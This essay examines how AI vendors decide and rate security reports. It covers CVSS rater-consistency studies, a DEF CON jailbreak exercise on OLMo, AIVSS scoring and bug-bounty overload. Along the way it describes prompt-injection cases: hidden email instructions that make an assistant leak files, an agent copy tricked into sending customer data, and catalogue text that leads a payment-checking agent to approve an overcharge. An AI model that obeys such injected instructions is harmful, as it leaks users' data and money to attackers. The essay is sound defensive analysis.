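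According to CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026), neither Anthropic nor the analysts consulted disputed the facts. They disagreed about whether the vendor should ship a secure product or the customer's security staff should change the settings.

### Which refusals are about severity?

One way to tell a severity judgement from a scope test is to imagine the same report describing far more harm. If the company's reason for its decision would still apply, it was deciding what counts as a flaw; otherwise, it was judging severity.

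| Reason for refusal | Report | Would much greater harm change the answer? | Kind of decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No boundary crossed | Commands in Copilot's sandbox | Only if the attacker got out of the sandbox | Scope test |
| The user consented | Claude's desktop extensions; file names in GitHub Copilot Chat | No | Scope test |
| Expected behaviour | Hidden characters in Gemini | Not if the harm still came from deceiving the user | Mostly a scope test |
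| Low severity | Copilot reports that affect only the reporter or expose low-privilege information | Yes | Severity judgement |

The sandbox and low-severity rows are inferred from Microsoft's general statement, because the company didn't give a separate reason for each of Russell's findings.

Microsoft's argument that an attack affects only the reporter is a severity judgement, even though the bounty lists it as an exclusion. The exclusion no longer applies once the attack reaches someone else's data. The argument about low-privilege information is also a severity judgement in principle, but it becomes a scope test because the bounty excludes all system prompts.

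Google's refusal is harder to classify. Google called the attack social engineering, which it doesn't treat as a security bug. But it also claimed that a change wouldn't make users any safer, which is an argument about harm and resembles the comparison with existing tools in Anthropic's jailbreak scale. If that claim were true, hidden characters would add nothing to an attacker's abilities and a very low rating would be fair. Google could test it by showing some people the visible lie and others the version in which Gemini repeats the lie, then counting how many in each group are fooled.

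Consent is the reason that depends least on harm. Anthropic's reply would be the same even if the calendar event erased every file on the computer. Some limit is necessary, because a company can't be responsible for everything its customers install. But consent and unusual settings also reduce the number of likely victims, and a bug bar can reflect that with a lower rating. In Microsoft's general bug bar, a flaw that works only in a special set-up often drops by a level. Anthropic could have rated the calendar attack below Critical for the same reason and still treated it as a flaw to fix.

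Researchers have their own reasons to prefer high ratings. Aim, Varonis, FireTail and LayerX are all security companies, and FireTail built a detector for hidden characters after Google's refusal. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) describes an instinctive suspicion of such companies' reports because so many are overhyped, but calls one of them sobering. Zenity, a security company, had copied the design of a customer-service agent built with Microsoft's tools, emailed the copy a prompt injection, and received customer data in the reply.

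Under the Microsoft 365 Copilot bounty, a flaw like Zenity's might earn nothing if Microsoft blamed the agent's insecure design on the customer who built it. But the people whose data leaked would have had no say in the agent's design or in which tools it could use. A customer's consent is a weak reason for refusing a report when the flaw harms other people.

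## Do severity ratings stay consistent between raters, over time and under load?

Two people who use a bug bar to rate the same flaw are supposed to choose the same row, which Doug and Tina failed to do with DREAD's scores. A company could test its bug bar by having two analysts rate a batch of old reports independently and counting how often they choose the same level. It could repeat the test a year later with the same analysts and reports, giving them the original notes on how the product was set up. If no row covers a kind of flaw, several analysts could rate the report before they discuss it.

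No company seems to have published a test of whether its AI bug bar produces consistent ratings. Piao and colleagues studied what vendors promise in their policies, not how they decide on reports. The closest evidence is about CVSS, which security staff have used long enough for researchers to compare thousands of ratings.

### 196 people and eight flaws

In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Julia Wunder and colleagues recruited 196 people who used CVSS at work and had done so for six and a half years on average. Each person read descriptions of four flaws, drawn from a set of eight, and scored them with version 3.1. The researchers concentrated on three of the eight questions that CVSS asks:

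| Flaw | Question | Most common answer | Share who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A link that makes a website run the attacker's code in the victim's browser | Must a victim do something? | Yes | 76% |
| A web page where the attacker has already stored such code | Must a victim do something? | Yes | 58% |
| Malicious content that attacks the Chrome browser | Does the attack come over the network? | Yes | About 70% |
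| A malicious PDF opened in Adobe Acrobat | Does the attack come over the network? | No, it is local | About 60% |
| Each of five flaws | Does the damage spread beyond the vulnerable component? | No | About 60% |

In the second row, the official guidance counts visiting the page as an action by the victim, but 42% of the participants said no action was needed. Two participants picked at random would give the same answer only 51% of the time (0.58² + 0.42²).

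Experience didn't help, but people who consulted the official documents while scoring did better. About 30% of participants had never read them. One participant admitted to choosing "Physical" as the route of attack to force the score down to Low, the rating he thought was right. An analyst with a bug bar could cheat the same way by deciding on a level and then looking for a row that gives it.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of their flaws again. They changed 51 of the 118 severity ratings, raising 27 and lowering 24. This looks like noise, because a change in strictness would have moved most of them in one direction.

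The researchers picked questions and flaws that experienced raters had said caused arguments, so the results probably exaggerate how much people disagree about an average flaw.

### Companies that disagree with themselves

Professional security teams also disagree on ratings. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compared NVD's ratings of 44,180 flaws with those from the organisations that issue CVE numbers, many of which are software vendors. For 194 of the 266 organisations, the median flaw had at least one of its eight answers different from NVD's. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation* (2025) appears to give a similar result for a sample of 40 Microsoft flaws. Of 320 answers, 263 matched, an average of more than one mismatch per flaw.

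Zhang and colleagues also grouped flaws that an organisation had described in identical words, with the same type of weakness and the same product. Microsoft gave different scores to flaws within the same group in 75 of 159 groups. NVD did so in 62 of those 159 groups, while Cisco did so in only 4 of its 41.

Microsoft may have had good reason for the difference. Analysts told the researchers that organisations reuse template descriptions, so two flaws with the same wording may do different amounts of damage. Vendors also know things about their products that they don't publish. But an outsider reading the two entries can't tell whether the difference is justified or a mistake.

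Raters seem to agree more easily about how much harm an attack can do than about how hard it is to carry out, at least in one of the cases studied closely. The flaw let an attacker break out of a container, an isolated space in which a program runs. NVD and three Linux companies all gave it the maximum score for harm, but they split evenly on whether the attack was complex. Two analysts who had carried out the attack said it required high privileges, whereas NVD and two of the companies had said it required none.

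Organisations' severity scores seem to agree with NVD's more than they used to. The share of organisations whose score for the median flaw differed from NVD's fell from 48% before 2025 to 16% between February 2025 and March 2026, and descriptions became longer over the same period. However, a flaw counts as agreement in both percentages if NVD hasn't published its own score, so the share would also fall if NVD scored fewer flaws.

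Among AI flaws, EchoLeak is the obvious example of a split rating, although Microsoft and NIST disagreed on only two of the eight questions. Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) and Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* list the two full sets of answers, and the CVSS formula shows how much each disputed one adds:

| Does the damage spread beyond Copilot? | Can the attacker alter data? | Score | Band |
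|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 7.5 | High |
| No | To a limited extent | 8.2 | High |
| Yes | No | 8.6 | High |
| Yes | To a limited extent | 9.3 | Critical |

The first question is the one on which Wunder's participants split 60 to 40 for every flaw.

### Would a short table do better?

Analysts make fewer judgments with a bug bar than with CVSS, so they have fewer chances to disagree. CVSS 3.1 has eight questions with 2,592 possible combinations of answers, while Microsoft's AI table rates a prompt injection by what the attacker can do and whether the victim has to interact. If two analysts agree on any one question 90% of the time, and their disagreements on different questions are independent, they will match on all eight CVSS questions in 43% of cases and on both of Microsoft's in 81%.

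The drawback is that each answer matters more. An analyst who gets one of the two disputed EchoLeak questions wrong may still arrive at the right CVSS band, as the table shows, but under Microsoft's AI table, an analyst who misjudges whether the attack requires a click will assign the wrong severity.

People can also misjudge whether a click counts as user action. Wunder's participants split almost evenly over whether visiting a web page does, and asking an assistant for a summary is very similar. Microsoft gives an example of such a request in a separate article, but it should also put the example in the table, since so many raters never open the supporting documents.

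Microsoft's analysts probably agree more often than Wunder's volunteers. They work on a smaller range of products, and they can ask the engineers and argue with each other before settling on a rating. In Wunder's survey, 55% of participants said colleagues always or often reviewed their scores. A company's final ratings may therefore be much more consistent than individuals' first answers.

### Two days at DEF CON

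AI flaws raise questions that CVSS raters rarely face. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt to judge many such flaws quickly. In August 2024, at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas, 495 people spent two days looking for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. They submitted 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

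A panel of researchers from the institute and its safety partner, the UL Research Institutes, judged the reports. They asked whether the flaw was significant, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted OLMo's published documentation. The panel didn't use severity levels, and the paper gives no rate of agreement between judges, so the exercise shows where the judges had difficulty but not how consistent they were.

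The panel gave a report a full review only after it had passed quicker checks. The panel returned most reports to participants at the first stage as insignificant. Typically, a participant had found one prompt that produced one bad answer, while the judges wanted evidence that the model failed systematically.

The payment for a single successful jailbreak prompt then changed twice in a day. At first, it earned nothing. During the first day, the panel introduced $50 awards for interesting single prompts, alongside $500 for systematic failures. Participants could mass-produce jailbreaks and collect $50 for each, so at the end of that day the panel stopped paying for them individually. One security engineer was frustrated by both the original standard and the later change, but eventually learned what the judges wanted and left with $2,350.

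Harm was hard to judge even when the evidence was good, because an answer could be dangerous or harmless depending on why the user wanted it. Some material is also illegal or taboo in one country and celebrated in another. The judges had to check whether a chemical formula described a dangerous substance, and they consulted legal experts about other reports. A written table could have set the award sizes in advance, but the judges would still have needed this knowledge.

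Another participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it false. This was a valid flaw because the documentation had claimed that the model supported all common uses. The panel responded by changing the documentation to say that OLMo wasn't meant for legal advice. McGregor and colleagues argue that the new wording makes harm less likely among responsible users. That may be true, but later reports of the same behaviour would be invalid because they would no longer contradict the documentation, even though the model would mislead users just as badly.

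### Newer attempts to rate AI flaws

The best recent result comes from *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets AI agents make purchases for people. Eight raters from universities and industry scored threats to the protocol using AIVSS, OWASP's scoring system for AI. All eight rated the same 5 threats, and another 20 threats had four raters each. Of the 120 ratings, 111 matched the severity level that the paper's own rater had given. Pairs of raters agreed 92% of the time.

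That is far better than Wunder's results, because the raters practised on two examples first and knew exactly which version of the system to imagine. They also chose answers from which the researchers calculated a severity, instead of choosing the severity themselves. A bug-bar team could copy all of this.

The scale also made agreement easier. The formula averages a flaw's CVSS score with A, a count out of ten of features that make AI agents riskier, such as memory and the ability to use tools:

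score = 0.97 × (CVSS + A) / 2

The multiplier is 0.97 because the attacks exist only as demonstrations. One threat, in which an attacker reuses a customer's payment authorisation, has a CVSS score of 8.9 and four out of ten points for agent features. Its final score is 6.3, so including the agent features, which were meant to raise the severity, lowered it from High to Medium. Even a flaw with a CVSS score of 10 would need at least 8.5 feature points to count as Critical. Only 8 of the paper's 48 threats reached High, and raters will agree fairly often on a scale that puts most flaws at Medium or below.

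Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.52 to 0.98, so the true agreement could be mediocre or excellent.

Raters can also agree and still have the wrong priorities. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared how experts ranked 20 risks with how often those risks appeared in a large collection of incidents. Experts ranked prompt injection first, but it was twelfth by incident frequency. They ranked misinformation thirteenth, but it was second by frequency. Across the 17 risks the researchers could measure, the agreement between the two rankings was so weak that chance could explain it.

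Incident data show how often a problem occurs and gets noticed, not how much harm each case does, so experts could be right to worry more about prompt injection. The ranks are also uncertain, and prompt injection could plausibly be anywhere from fourth to eighteenth. Still, the comparison fits poorly with Microsoft's AI table, which has a Critical rating for prompt injection and no severity rating for false content.

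*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) used three language models to score 56 attacks with DREAD, CVSS and two other systems, because asking human experts would have taken too much work. The researchers checked the models' reasoning, but the study can't show whether human analysts would agree.

Automated judges also disagree with each other. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) proposes giving two judges the same answers from a model and measuring how often they differ on whether an attack succeeded. Suppose an attack on Maria's assistant runs 100 times, and one judge counts 55 successes while the other counts 45 from the same answers. Only the first count would satisfy OpenAI's 50% rule.

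### When the product changes around the flaw

Even perfectly consistent analysts should sometimes change a rating. The harm a flaw can do depends on what surrounds it, and AI products change often. In this invented history of Maria's assistant, the flaw is always that it follows instructions hidden in an email:

| Month | What the vendor changes | What a stranger can now do | Rating under Microsoft's AI table |
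|---|---|---|---|
| January | Nothing; the assistant can only read and summarise email | Alter the summary | Content-related issue |
| March | Connects the assistant to shared files and lets summaries load images | Steal the salary file without a click | Critical |
| May | Blocks images from unknown websites | Steal the file if Maria clicks a link | Important |
| August | Turns on link previews, which open every link automatically | Steal the file without a click | Critical |

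Each rating is correct for the month in which it was given. The engineers who turned on link previews in August made the flaw Critical again, although none of them changed the model and they may never have heard of the flaw.

A researcher who reported the flaw in January would have fared worst. Her report would have described odd text in a summary, and the vendor would have closed it without assigning a severity. Two months later the same flaw could empty the company's shared folders, but nobody would have had a reason to reopen the report.

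An update to an agent's instructions can have the same effect. *Beyond the Mandate* describes an attack on a shopping agent whose user wants a camera for at most $50. A second agent checks each proposed payment and raises an alarm if it exceeds the limit. The developers then update the second agent's instructions to let it accept a higher amount when the circumstances seem to justify it. A dishonest merchant writes in his catalogue that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of "headroom". The second agent now lets the request through, although the old instructions would have required an alarm. The user approves the request because there was no warning, and the merchant charges $80.

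The system's settings also matter. During the DEF CON exercise, the judges discovered that OLMo's safety filter was set up more permissively than they had expected. When the filter detected a harmful request, it prompted the model again with added instructions to refuse, instead of blocking the answer. This made jailbreaks easier. Participants couldn't see the setting, so they couldn't tell whether they had found a weakness in the model or in how the filter was connected.

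An AI severity rating needs a date, a model version and a list of what the system could access at the time. A vendor could also require a new rating whenever a product gains access to data or the ability to act, or stops asking for confirmation. Re-rating every closed report would be a lot of work, but searching those reports for prompt injections against the changed product would be manageable.

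Without such a record, nobody can tell why two ratings of the same flaw differ. The product or the rules may have changed, or the analyst may have made a mistake. Vendors revise their AI policies often, and a jailbreak rating can fall just because a rival releases a stronger model.

### When too many reports arrive

Staff can apply a bug bar only to the reports they read. Since 2025, people using AI tools have sent some programmes far more reports than their staff can check. Most of these reports concern ordinary software, not AI systems, but AI security reports arrive through similar channels.

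The clearest figures come from curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data over the internet. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, told Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports* that more than 15% of submissions used to be real vulnerabilities. From 2025 the share was below 5%, and the project received twice as many reports as in 2024. At those rates, 100 reports in 2024 would have included more than 15 real vulnerabilities, and 200 reports in 2025 would have included fewer than 10. The team would have had to read an average of more than 20 reports to find a real one, up from fewer than seven.

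The reports also take longer to dismiss. Stenberg said bad reports used to be easy to spot, but the new ones are long, detailed and plausible until somebody checks them. At one point curl received seven reports in 16 hours, and none described a vulnerability. He ended curl's bug bounty in January 2026.

Other programmes have changed since. In July, Hale (2026) reported in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* that GitHub now has separate public and private schemes. On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source programme, though it still handles those sent earlier and has promised an update in early 2027. According to Markovic, the programme's page now lists no reward for product vulnerabilities in any of its four tiers, including the one for flagship projects.

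Michiel Prins, a co-founder of HackerOne, thinks curl isn't typical. He told Computer Weekly that open-source projects have small teams, while most of HackerOne's customers pay for staff and software to filter reports before their own engineers see them. His point is reasonable, though HackerOne sells that filtering. An AI company with a large security team can presumably handle more reports than Stenberg could.

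Closing a programme shuts out a whole category of reports before anyone has rated their severity, so a flaw that lets a stranger take over a server is treated the same as a misspelt error message. Google directs researchers to its other programmes, and a determined researcher may still get a serious flaw to the right engineer, but she has to find out which programme will accept it. Katie Moussouris made a related objection to narrowing a programme's scope, arguing that attackers have never respected scope restrictions.

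A quota can also delay a serious report. Suppose a programme allows new researchers one open report at a time. A student reports a Low flaw in Maria's assistant on Monday and discovers the salary attack on Tuesday. She can't submit the attack until somebody closes the first report, which may take weeks. The limit protects analysts from a person who sends fifty worthless reports, but it applies regardless of severity.

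Filtering by reputation is more selective. McGregor and colleagues recommend it after their experience at DEF CON, and Bugcrowd offers its clients a filter based on the outcomes of a researcher's earlier reports. It should work well on average, but the reports it wrongly rejects will come mainly from newcomers, whose first reports can be as serious as anyone else's. A programme could reduce the damage by reading a random sample of the rejected reports and counting the severe flaws in it.

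Overload could be particularly bad for reports about AI flaws, because analysts have to repeat the attack to confirm it. If a long queue leaves time for only a few attempts, an attack that works only some of the time may fail in all of them, and the analyst would then close a valid and perhaps Critical report as impossible to reproduce.

A company that tested its bug bar only on reports with a severity rating would miss serious flaws in reports it had closed without a rating, filtered out or never opened. Its analysts might agree on every rating even if the report of the year's worst flaw had been rejected. To find such flaws, the company would have to include unrated reports in the test.
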